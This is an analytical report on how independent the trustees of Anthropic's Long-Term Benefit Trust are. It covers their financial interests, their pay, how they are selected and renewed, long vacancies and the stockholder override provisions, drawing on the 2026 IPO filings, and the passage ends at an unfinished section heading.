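# Trustee independence in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

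## What the Trust is and which documents govern it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware trust that elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. It has places for five trustees, whom Anthropic calls "financially disinterested", meaning that they have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to give people other than investors some power over its board, and kept it when the company went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that by then the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, and one of the five trustee positions was vacant.

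Anthropic's design lets others rewrite the trustees' powers under some conditions, so the trustees' lack of shares doesn't settle whether they can oversee the company independently. On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when the company's commercial interests and its mission conflict, and recalled what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back, while most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out.

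### How stockholders control a board, and what a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic's September 2023 announcement of the Trust begins with the ordinary rules for a US corporation. A board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who runs the staff. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors owe stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally on their behalf, and stockholders can sue directors who breach them. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares to tie their wealth to the stock price. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a member of the public harmed by a board's decision has no vote on who serves on it.

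Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) compared the company's filings and found that the 2021 version instead referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

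This form binds a board less than it may seem to. In 2023 Anthropic described the balancing as something Delaware law permits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes it as a requirement. The two descriptions are closer than they look. Directors must weigh all three interests, but they have wide room to decide how much each one counts, and stockholders still elect them.

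Anthropic said in 2023 that it went beyond the public benefit form because that form lets directors consider the public but neither makes them answerable to it nor aligns their incentives with its interests.

The underlying argument is about externalities, the harms or benefits that a deal brings to people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, so its accounts reflect their interests. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for harms or pay for benefits. Anthropic reasoned that the larger a company's externalities are, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public. It expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as great benefits to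 health and safety. Law and custom, which restrain other hazardous industries, had not caught up with AI.

The externalities argument is fairly persuasive as a diagnosis but weaker as a case for this particular remedy. Societies mostly deal with factory pollution through regulators and courts, whose authority does not depend on the factory's consent, and the argument does not show that a body set up by the company can do the same work. Anthropic's case for a private arrangement rests on the claim that public law was lagging in 2023, which weakens as legislation is passed.

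Anthropic also gave the Trust a narrow purpose, which was to deal with extreme events. Its example was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by governments, even when they could gain by skipping those steps to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to get involved in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit were usually aligned.

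### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, a trustee looks after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit named people, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees.

Delaware allows trusts for noncharitable purposes under title 12, section 3556 of its code. That part of the code covered only graves and monuments until the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Amending Titles 10 and 12 of the Delaware Code* changed its title from "Cemeteries" to "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes". Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust for a declared purpose is valid so long as the purpose is not impossible to attain, even if the trust is not charitable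 and has no identifiable beneficiary. The trust document can appoint someone to enforce the trust, and the section provides for a substitute if that person is missing or no longer willing and able to serve.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the fullest early description of who can enforce the Trust. It was written by John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, all of whom advised Anthropic on the design. They say Anthropic itself can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. Both are on the side that the Trust is supposed to oversee. Enforcing a trust means holding trustees to its terms, not telling them how to vote. Still, the lawyers name no enforcer who represents the public, so if the trustees were too timid with the company, only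 the company and its investors would be entitled to complain.

Delaware law also protects the purpose of such a trust. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), nobody may alter or eliminate a noncharitable purpose except in ways the code sets out. This protection is limited because a trust can keep its purpose but lose the means to pursue it. The trustees' means come from stock, and the terms of that stock are in a corporate document outside the Trust.

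The Trust has five voting trustees, who make its decisions, and an administrative trustee. In this report, "trustee" alone always means a voting trustee. The administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers. Its role is to ensure that Delaware's law and courts govern the Trust, and it has no part in choosing directors.

### Class T stock

Because only stockholders can elect and remove directors, Anthropic had to make the Trust a stockholder. It created Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold and which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. These Trust-elected directors, called Class T directors in the 2026 filing, sit on Anthropic's board and are not trustees. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or the setting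 of strategy.

The first version of Class T stock let the Trust elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years of the start. It said the slow handover gave it a chance to correct mistakes and reflected its view that young companies work better with few people to consult. The stock also entitles the Trust to notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. Notice gives the trustees time to object or to talk to the directors they elected, but it doesn't let them veto the action.

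Class T stock is designed to have almost no investment value. Morley and colleagues described its economic rights as limited and its financial claim as very small, whereas Anthropic states in the S-1 that it has none. The Trust exchanged its 1,000 shares for one under a September 2026 amendment, which loops (2026) described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on the online forum LessWrong. The exchange did not change the Trust's voting rights, which belong to the class regardless of the number of shares.

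### From a committee to a Trust

In 2021, soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote the idea for the Trust into the documents for its Series A, its first large investment round, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic says that in the meantime it looked for candidates and had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Besides Morley and the Wilson Sonsini partners, it consulted Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors. When the Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter, created Class T stock and gave it to the Trust.

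The same amendment added a board seat for Series C and later investors, to give investors their own director. Anthropic's board also chose the first five trustees, after a year-long search. None of this discredits the Trust, since somebody has to appoint the first members of any new body. But the public, whose interests the trustees are to weigh, had no part in a founding that involved the company, its lawyers and its investors.

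Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to offer as an example to others. It also cited the Trust's experimental nature to justify the "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

### The documents, and when outsiders could read them

For most of the Trust's existence, people outside Anthropic judged it from summaries. The most detailed were the 2023 announcement and the lawyers' article, both of which came from people who had helped design the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post by AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, counted only three public sources of information. The post argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. That was a fair complaint about the evidence, but it could not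 establish that the Trust was powerless, because the document that would have settled the question was private.

One governing document, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, is filed with the state of Delaware and was available to anyone who asked for it. The same project's writer obtained it in June 2024, along with its past versions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported one new fact of moderate importance, the size of the votes needed to change the Trust's terms, and maintained the writer's earlier concerns.

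The trust agreement took more than two years longer to become public. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026. Reuters journalists saw a copy in late September, and their story, carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), revealed the co-founders' planned voting majority. On 7 October, loops wrote that the trust agreement and the voting agreement were still not public, and that the Trust had no obligation to file anything publicly. Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reviewed its 33 exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founder agreement as Exhibit 99.2.

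| Document | What it controls | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The classes of stock and their rights, including Class T; who elects which directors; the public benefit purpose; how to amend these terms | Available from Delaware throughout; charters and bylaws attached to the S-1 as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Trust agreement | The trustees' duties, selection and powers; who can enforce the Trust; how the Trust can change | 26 October 2026, as Exhibit 99.1 |
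| Voting agreement | Some definitions on which the certificate relies, such as "Founders"; possibly how the Trust votes | Still private on 7 October 2026; not in Rijo's list of exhibits |
| Agreement on information and resources | What the trustees can request from Anthropic, and what Anthropic can withhold | Summary only, from Morley and colleagues; not in Rijo's list of exhibits |
| Founder agreement | The co-founders' company, which holds Class F stock with 50.1% of general stockholder votes | 26 October 2026, as Exhibit 99.2 |

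The two documents missing from the exhibit list both bear on independence. loops inferred from the certificate that the Trust is a party to the voting agreement, and suggested that the agreement might commit the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. This is a guess about an unseen contract. The exhibits include a stockholders' agreement, which is the natural place to look for any surviving commitment of this kind.

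More is known about the agreement on information and resources. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, including to protect confidential customer information and to avoid effort or expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. A trustee who wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore depends on the company for the answer. How often Anthropic can properly refuse depends on the exact wording of those exceptions, which a summary doesn't provide.

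The terms proposed in the S-1 have taken effect. Anthropic filed a first amendment on 2 November, and the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to the pricing notice from Anthropic (2026). The sale closed on 20 November, according to a further notice from Anthropic (2026). The S-1's cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the accuracy of the prospectus, so the SEC's declaration is not an endorsement.

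Anthropic nonetheless worded the filing more carefully, including where it describes the Trust's independence. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the Trust "is an independent body". When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and cited the fact that they hold no equity. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body. Lawyers write securities filings with liability in mind, so the softer phrase is not an admission that the trustees lack independence. But it states an aim and does not establish whether the Trust has met it.

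### Five tests of independence

Trustee independence can mean independence from at least two groups, the investors who want a return and the co-founders who manage the company. A trustee could be independent of one while depending on the other. Morley and colleagues describe a balance between "a degree of independence" and a close working relationship with Anthropic, and the designers did not seek complete separation.

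A trustee's financial independence depends on whether they gain or lose when Anthropic does well or badly. Owning no shares helps, but pay, an employer's dealings with the company and gifts to a trustee's organisation can also matter. Independence also depends on who picks, renews and can remove the trustees, since people tend to be careful around those who decide whether they stay.

A trustee might pass on both counts and still have little power. The test of power is what the trustees can achieve by electing directors, who make their own decisions once elected. The test of override is how many votes it takes to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and who holds those votes. The answer has changed with the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

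The trustees' conduct is the hardest aspect of their independence to judge from outside. A board seat left empty for months, or a director chosen over management's objections, would be evidence that the trust agreement itself can't provide. When the trustees are silent, outsiders can't easily tell whether they agree with the company or are deferring to it.

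## Checking that trustees have no financial interest

Anthropic has described the trustees' finances in four ways since 2023, and it hasn't promised the same thing each time. In the original announcement, it called the trustees "financially disinterested" and wrote of arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in the company. When Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined the Trust, Anthropic wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) used the same words in January for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. In July, when Bernanke joined, Anthropic wrote more specifically that trustees hold no equity, don't share in profits, and "are compensated only for their time and service". In the S-1, Anthropic again used "financially disinterested", but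 only to describe what it intends the Trust to be.

The July wording covers the least but is the easiest to check, because share records can show whether a trustee owns equity. Whether someone is "disinterested" is a matter of judgement, since people can have an interest in a company's success without owning any of it. Of these statements, only the July notice mentions pay, so a reader of the earlier ones could reasonably have assumed that the trustees were unpaid. The appointment notices describe trustees when they join, and don't cover what they may acquire later or how soon after leaving they may work for the company.

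Any binding definition of financial interest would be in the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1 to the S-1), not in a press notice. The text of that exhibit was not available for this report, so the analysis below tests Anthropic's published descriptions, and the agreement could be stricter or looser. In their 2023 article, Morley and the other lawyers explain how trustees consult the company and how long they serve, but don't discuss trustees' pay or indirect interests.

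### Which interests the wording covers

The table compares the July 2026 wording with the broadest reasonable reading of "no financial stake".

| Interest | Does the July 2026 wording cover it? | Would a broad reading cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares in the trustee's own name | Yes | Yes |
| Options to buy Anthropic shares | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic shares held through a fund | Unclear | Yes, perhaps with an exception for diversified funds |
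| Shares held by a spouse or child | No | Yes |
| Pay for serving as a trustee | It permits this, with no stated limit | It would have to permit some pay, but could cap it |
| A past or future job at Anthropic | No | Yes, if Anthropic still owes the trustee money or the two are discussing a job |
| Shares in a rival, supplier or lender | No | Yes, if Anthropic's fortunes noticeably affect their value |
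| Money from Anthropic or its founders to an organisation the trustee runs | No | Yes |

An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Its holder gains when the share price rises, much as a stockholder does, so it would be odd to read "no equity" as allowing options.

Indirect holdings are harder for trustees to avoid in a listed company than in a private one. A trustee would mostly have to invest in a private fund to own an indirect piece of a private company, whereas an ordinary retirement fund can buy a listed company's shares without the trustee choosing to. The amounts are likely to be small. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund in which a trustee had $500,000, the trustee would indirectly own $10,000 of its stock, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $500. Many conflict-of-interest rules exempt diversified funds for this reason. A ban on all indirect holdings would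 affect trustees with little at stake, while a ban on direct holdings alone would miss a trustee with a large position in a venture fund whose main asset was Anthropic.

Family holdings could matter far more. A trustee whose spouse received shares while working at Anthropic might belong to a household with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and the statement that trustees "hold no equity" would still be literally true. Nothing in Anthropic's notices suggests that any trustee is in this position, but the notices don't address family holdings.

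Shares in other companies can create an interest too, because several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. According to Rijo, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying out. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%. On 27 October, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. A 12% stake would be worth $180 billion at that valuation, so a trustee with a lot of Amazon stock would have a real, if diluted, reason to care about Anthropic's price. A trustee with shares in a rival might instead gain from seeing Anthropic held back. That would also compromise the trustee's judgement, although people who worry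 about capture by the company tend to overlook it.

The clearest gap in the published wording is future employment, and one trustee has already left to work for Anthropic. In January 2026 Anthropic said that Cuéllar planned to return to Stanford University in July. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had served for about seven months on a body that is supposed to be independent of the management he joined.

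None of this shows that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, and it isn't clear from the accounts when he and Anthropic began to discuss it. But a job offer is not equity, a share of profits or pay for serving on the Trust, so a trustee could negotiate one and still fit the July description. A broader rule would make trustees disclose such talks and abstain from votes while they lasted, and could also impose a waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company. Anthropic mentions none of these measures in its notices. This gap deserves more attention than index funds, because a senior job at a company of Anthropic's size can be worth more than most of the shareholdings that the rule excludes.

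### Who pays the trustees, and how much

Anthropic's July notice confirms that trustees are paid but doesn't state the amount or who pays it. Anthropic is most likely the payer, though this is a strong inference rather than an established fact. The Trust's main asset is its Class T stock, which has no economic rights and so can't pay a dividend, and none of the published descriptions mentions any other source of income, such as an endowment. The Trust also relies on Anthropic for other resources, under their agreement on information and resources.

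Who can change the trustees' pay matters as much as where the money comes from. If Anthropic's board sets the pay, the directors decide what their supervisors earn, while the trustees elect most of the directors. If the trustees set their own pay, they depend less on the company, but little restrains them except a complaint from Anthropic or its larger stockholders. Fixing the amount in the trust agreement would avoid both problems until somebody amended the agreement. Rijo lists fourteen material contracts among the exhibits. One covers directors' pay and none is described as covering trustees' pay, so the trust agreement is the first place to look.

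Fixed cash pay doesn't depend on the share price. But it can make a trustee want to stay, and because terms last only one year, the question of reappointment comes up often. The strength of this effect depends on the amount, which Anthropic hasn't announced. Few people who run large organisations would compromise their judgement to keep $20,000 a year, but $500,000 could rival a trustee's main salary. The phrase "compensated only for their time and service" would describe either fee.

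### A trustee who heads a charity

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the Trust. Kahn reported that the fund would donate to philanthropic organisations and might also support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that Anthropic could use the fund to support its mission in other ways.

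Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which would make 5% of the company worth about $48 billion. At the valuation expected in late October, it would be worth $75 billion. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from a machine-run site that compares news coverage with its sources, noted that the plan needed stockholders' approval. It also noted that the announcement did not specify how the fund would be governed or which class of shares it would hold.

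Suppose a trustee runs a health charity that spends $200 million a year and could win a $20 million grant from the fund. The trustee owns no Anthropic shares and takes a normal salary from the charity.

Under a narrow rule like the July wording, the trustee clearly has no financial interest and may vote on everything. The trustee holds no equity, doesn't share in profits, and receives nothing from Anthropic beyond pay for serving. The grant would go to the charity, and even if the fund gave shares instead of cash, the charity would own them.

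A broad rule would count benefits to an organisation that the trustee runs. The grant equals a tenth of the charity's annual spending, and raising money is a large part of its head's job, so the trustee would have an interest large enough to address. The charity could refrain from applying while its head served on the Trust, or the trustee could disclose the application and take no part in decisions about the fund.

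Recusal would work less well here than it usually does. The trustees' main power is to elect directors, who oversee the whole company. If Anthropic's executives had a say in who received grants, the trustee would have a reason to stay on good terms with them, even when choosing directors who might challenge them. Abstaining from occasional votes about the fund wouldn't remove that reason. A grants committee that management neither appointed nor advised would remove most of it, so the fund's governance matters more to the trustees' independence than its size. The share price also matters, since a 5% fall would take $3.75 billion off a $75 billion fund, but any one charity would bear only a small part of that loss.

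A rule that counted eligibility for a grant as a financial interest would be too broad, because it would disqualify almost anyone who ran a nonprofit. A more sensible rule would apply once someone had applied for a grant, received one or begun actively discussing one.

The example is close to the circumstances of real trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, and Fontaine runs a think tank that could receive donations. Cuéllar chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which gives grants, while he was a trustee. Kahn reported on both the fund and the trustees' jobs but described no grant or application connecting them. Eligibility alone is not misconduct, and these facts are no basis for saying that any trustee has a conflict over the fund.

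Anthropic's wealth can also reach nonprofits without going through the fund. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving and that large sums were about to reach philanthropies. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a document on donation matching and two irrevocable proxies, which let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote shares that two charities own. A trustee who ran one of these charities would work for an organization that owns Anthropic stock, and Amodei would control how that stock is voted. The proxies are public, so anyone assessing the trustees can check whether any of them works for a charity named in the proxies.

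A ban on personal stakes tends to favour candidates from charities, universities, think tanks and public service, because many people from the technology industry or finance would have to sell holdings first. The new philanthropic money is likely to reach those same kinds of institution. A rule written to exclude investors can therefore lead to a Trust full of people with a different connection to Anthropic's wealth, one that isn't in the July wording.

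### What trustees gain and lose by having no stake

The case for the rule is still good, and it is strongest when compared with the common practice of paying directors in shares. A director with $10 million of Anthropic stock might have to decide whether to hold back a new model for three months of further safety tests. If the delay would lower the share price by 5%, voting for it would cost the director $500,000. The director might vote for it anyway, but a trustee who held no shares could judge that vote with no money at stake.

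Rapid growth makes the difference larger. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, a stake worth $10 million at May's valuation would have been worth about $15.5 million at the valuation expected in October. Anyone with such a stake had a strong personal reason to want the share sale to go ahead on time and at a high price. If the July description is accurate, the trustees had no such reason. The rule also stops the company from winning over trustees with grants of stock. And because trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions, it spares them some suspicion of trading on inside information.

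Having no financial interest removes a trustee's motive to favour profit, but it doesn't supply a motive to oppose management. Large stockholders watch executives closely because mistakes cost them money. A trustee who opposes management gives up time, strains relationships and may lose the seat, while the benefits of a safer decision go to the public. Conscience, reputation and legal duty may be enough to make a trustee act, but they are the only motives left, and their strength varies a great deal from one person to another.

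Trustees may also favour commercial growth for reasons unrelated to their own money. Anthropic argued in 2023 that its safety research depends on building leading models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. A trustee who accepts this argument will often side with management. That isn't corruption, and the argument may be correct, but it means that trustees who own no shares could make the same decisions as a board of stockholders, for reasons that a financial disclosure form would not reveal.

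The rule also gives trustees no extra power to resist. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, a trustee with no financial interest and the courage to oppose them could still lose. The rule is useful mainly because it makes financial self-interest, a common explanation for a weak decision, less likely.

### Whether Trust-elected directors may own Anthropic stock

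Anthropic's published statements about financial interest cover trustees but not the directors they elect, so they don't stop a Trust-elected director from owning Anthropic shares or receiving them as pay. The exhibits Rijo lists include equity plans and a document on directors' pay. The list alone doesn't show whether outside directors receive stock, but that would be common.

This matters because the directors make the decisions. According to KSL, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the board's lead independent director, and its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, all three hold seats that the Trust fills. If they own significant amounts of stock, then the trustees' lack of a financial stake doesn't keep financial interest out of the directors' decision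 to release or delay a model.

Stock might give the trustees more influence over the directors they elect. Companies often grant directors shares that they keep only if they serve for some time. Because the Trust can remove the directors it elects, a director with a lot of stock still to earn would have more to lose by ignoring the trustees. That director would also lose more if the share price fell, and the two pressures could conflict on a costly safety decision. The trustees could avoid this problem by choosing people who agree to hold no stock, but Anthropic's statements don't mention such a policy.

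Directors' outside business can also raise questions. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had put on the board, resigned in May 2026, and loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest, without identifying one. If that guess is right, resigning may have been the proper response. US securities rules require a prospectus to list each director's shareholdings. The entries for Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in Anthropic's final prospectus, together with the exhibit on directors' pay, would show how much each of them stands to gain or lose.

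## Checking how trustees are chosen, renewed and removed

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and serving trustees have chosen all the others. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a year-long search with interviews. The board wanted people of strong character with a "deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". For later appointments, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before voting. The new trustee serves for one year and must win the trustees' support again to stay longer.

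Anthropic left the consultation out of its 2023 announcement, where it wrote only that the trustees would elect future trustees. The article by Morley and colleagues made the duty to consult public. Anthropic has since mentioned it in notices about new trustees, but in the vaguer phrase "in consultation with Anthropic", which doesn't show that the chief executive has a say.

### Who has served

| Trustee | Background on joining | Time on the Trust | Reason for leaving |
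|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 to late 2023 or early 2024 | A potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend | 2023 to spring 2024 | Joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
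| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 at the latest | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement | 2023 to January 2026 at the latest | Term ended |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security; former State Department and National Security Council official | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
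| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 | Became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

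Five of the nine people who have served as trustees have left. Anthropic gave the least informative explanation for Bahl and Robinson. It wrote in January 2026 that they had "concluded their terms", and didn't give a last day for either. They may have wanted to stop, or the other trustees may have decided not to keep them. Both praised Anthropic's leadership as they left, and there is no sign of a quarrel, but people rarely mention quarrels in a company's press notice.

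### How long places have stayed empty

| Period | Trustees in office | Empty places |
|---|---|---|
| At the 2023 announcement | Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano, Robinson | 0 |
| End of May 2024 to June 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 2 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, and Bahl and Robinson until their terms ended | At least 1 |
| January to July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 2 |
| July to August 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | 1 |
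| August to October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 2 |
| Since October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | 1 |

The Trust has not had five members since Matheny left. Two places were empty for about 20 of the 30 months between the end of May 2024 and the end of November 2026. The trustees took more than a year to fill either of the places left by Matheny and Christiano, but in 2026 they appointed three people in nine months. According to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese news story on Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic said in July that it would add another trustee after him. Stubbs joined in October, but by then Cuéllar's move to Anthropic had left another place empty.

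Vacancies concentrate power in the remaining trustees. The public summaries from Anthropic and its lawyers don't describe the voting threshold for appointments, but a common rule would be a simple majority of the trustees in office. Under that rule, a full Trust would need three votes to appoint someone. Between August and October 2026 two would have been enough, so two people could have chosen a member of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board. With four trustees, the vote could split evenly and nobody would be appointed.

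The trustees control these appointments, so the delays aren't evidence that Anthropic has kept the Trust short of members. The search could be slow because the trustees have high standards or because candidates decline. But a small Trust is easier to influence, whatever caused the delays. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers have mentioned a deadline for filling a vacancy.

### Trustees who choose their successors

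Morley and colleagues compared self-selection to the way directors of hospitals and other commercial nonprofits choose new members. Self-selection gives the trustees some independence because neither managers nor investors vote on who joins. Trustees chosen by investors would have much the same loyalties as an ordinary board, so there would be little reason to add them. Self-selection therefore helps prevent appointments from compromising the trustees' independence, just as the ban on financial interests is meant to prevent money from doing so.

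The Trust resembles a hospital board in how it votes on members, but not in its outside oversight. In the US, a state attorney general can act against a charity whose board neglects its purpose, and most large charities must publish annual tax returns. The Trust is not a charity, so if the trustees kept choosing agreeable but ineffective colleagues, no public official would be clearly responsible for correcting them, as an attorney general is for a hospital.

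Having trustees choose new trustees also extends the influence of the board's original choices. Anthropic's board had picked every trustee in office when Fontaine joined in 2025. One of them, Shah, has been in office for every later appointment. The link to the board has weakened because other trustees chose three of the four current trustees. Some of it remains, since people often choose colleagues who share their outlook.

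A majority of the Trust can also make itself permanent. If three of five trustees want to defer to management on most questions and the other two don't, the majority can replace those two with people who agree with it when their terms end, which will happen within a year. It would then face no opposition. A majority hostile to management could do the same. Nobody outside the Trust votes on the change, although stockholders with enough votes may be able to override the trustees altogether.

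### One-year terms

The only reason Morley and colleagues gave for the short terms was to have trustees "frequently reevaluated by their peers". This is a sensible answer to a weakness of self-selection, which is that no electorate can vote out a trustee who stops doing the work or grows too close to the company. With short terms, the other trustees can let that trustee's term expire without having to prove misconduct.

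The same rule makes each trustee depend on the others. Suppose trustees can't vote on their own reappointment and need a majority of the rest. On a full Trust, a trustee would need three of the other four votes. With three in office, a trustee would need both of the others' votes, so either one could block the reappointment. The vacancies of the past two and a half years would then have made individual trustees less secure. A trustee who wanted to confront Anthropic over a dangerous model would have to consider whether one cautious colleague might object, as well as whether the Trust as a whole would agree.

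This dependence matters less if the trustees respect dissent, and some pressure from colleagues is useful because it can stop a trustee from using the position to pursue a private cause. But a term of four or five years would still let peers review each other while giving a dissenter time to be proved right. The lawyers' stated reason supports regular review but doesn't explain why one year is better than three.

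There is little public evidence of how renewal works. Shah has served since 2023 and Fontaine since June 2025, so on one-year terms Shah must have stayed past several expiry dates and Fontaine past at least one. Anthropic mentioned no renewals when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, the month after Fontaine's first year ended. The trustees may hold a serious review each year, or they may reappoint each other as a formality. If reappointment is a formality, trustees are more secure than the one-year rule suggests, but the review that justified the short terms isn't happening.

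### Removal before a term ends

Anthropic has explained publicly how trustees join and how long they serve, but not who can remove one partway through a term. Its lawyers' article doesn't discuss this either. The binding rules should be in the trust agreement, and they could considerably change the assessment of trustees' independence.

Trustees' independence would be safest if only the other trustees could remove them, and only for listed causes such as serious misconduct, incapacity or acquiring a financial stake in Anthropic. Annual terms already make each trustee dependent on the others at renewal, and allowing them to remove a colleague without cause would make that dependence continuous. It would be much more damaging if Anthropic's board or chief executive could remove a trustee, because the trustees would then be supervising people who could dismiss them, and choosing their own successors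 would hardly matter.

Because Anthropic can enforce the Trust, it may also be able to ask a court to remove a trustee, which courts can generally do when a trustee seriously breaches a trust's terms. A lawsuit is a much weaker threat than a power of dismissal, since a judge would want evidence of a breach and a disagreement about safety wouldn't be one. It could still be expensive and unpleasant for a trustee, particularly if nobody has promised to pay their legal costs.

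The renewal rules deserve at least as much attention as the removal rules, because even strong protection against removal would last less than a year at a time. A trustee who angers colleagues in March and whose term ends in June can lose the seat in three months, without any accusation or hearing. The departure might then be announced publicly as the conclusion of a term, as Bahl's and Robinson's were.

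The agreement should also set a quorum, the minimum number of trustees who must take part in a decision, and specify what happens if too few remain. A rule that let Anthropic's board fill long-standing vacancies would deserve particular attention, because the company could gain influence by waiting. The agreement might also keep trustees in office after their terms expire until the Trust chooses replacements. This would prevent accidental vacancies, but it would also let the trustees avoid an annual vote.

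### Consultation without a stated veto

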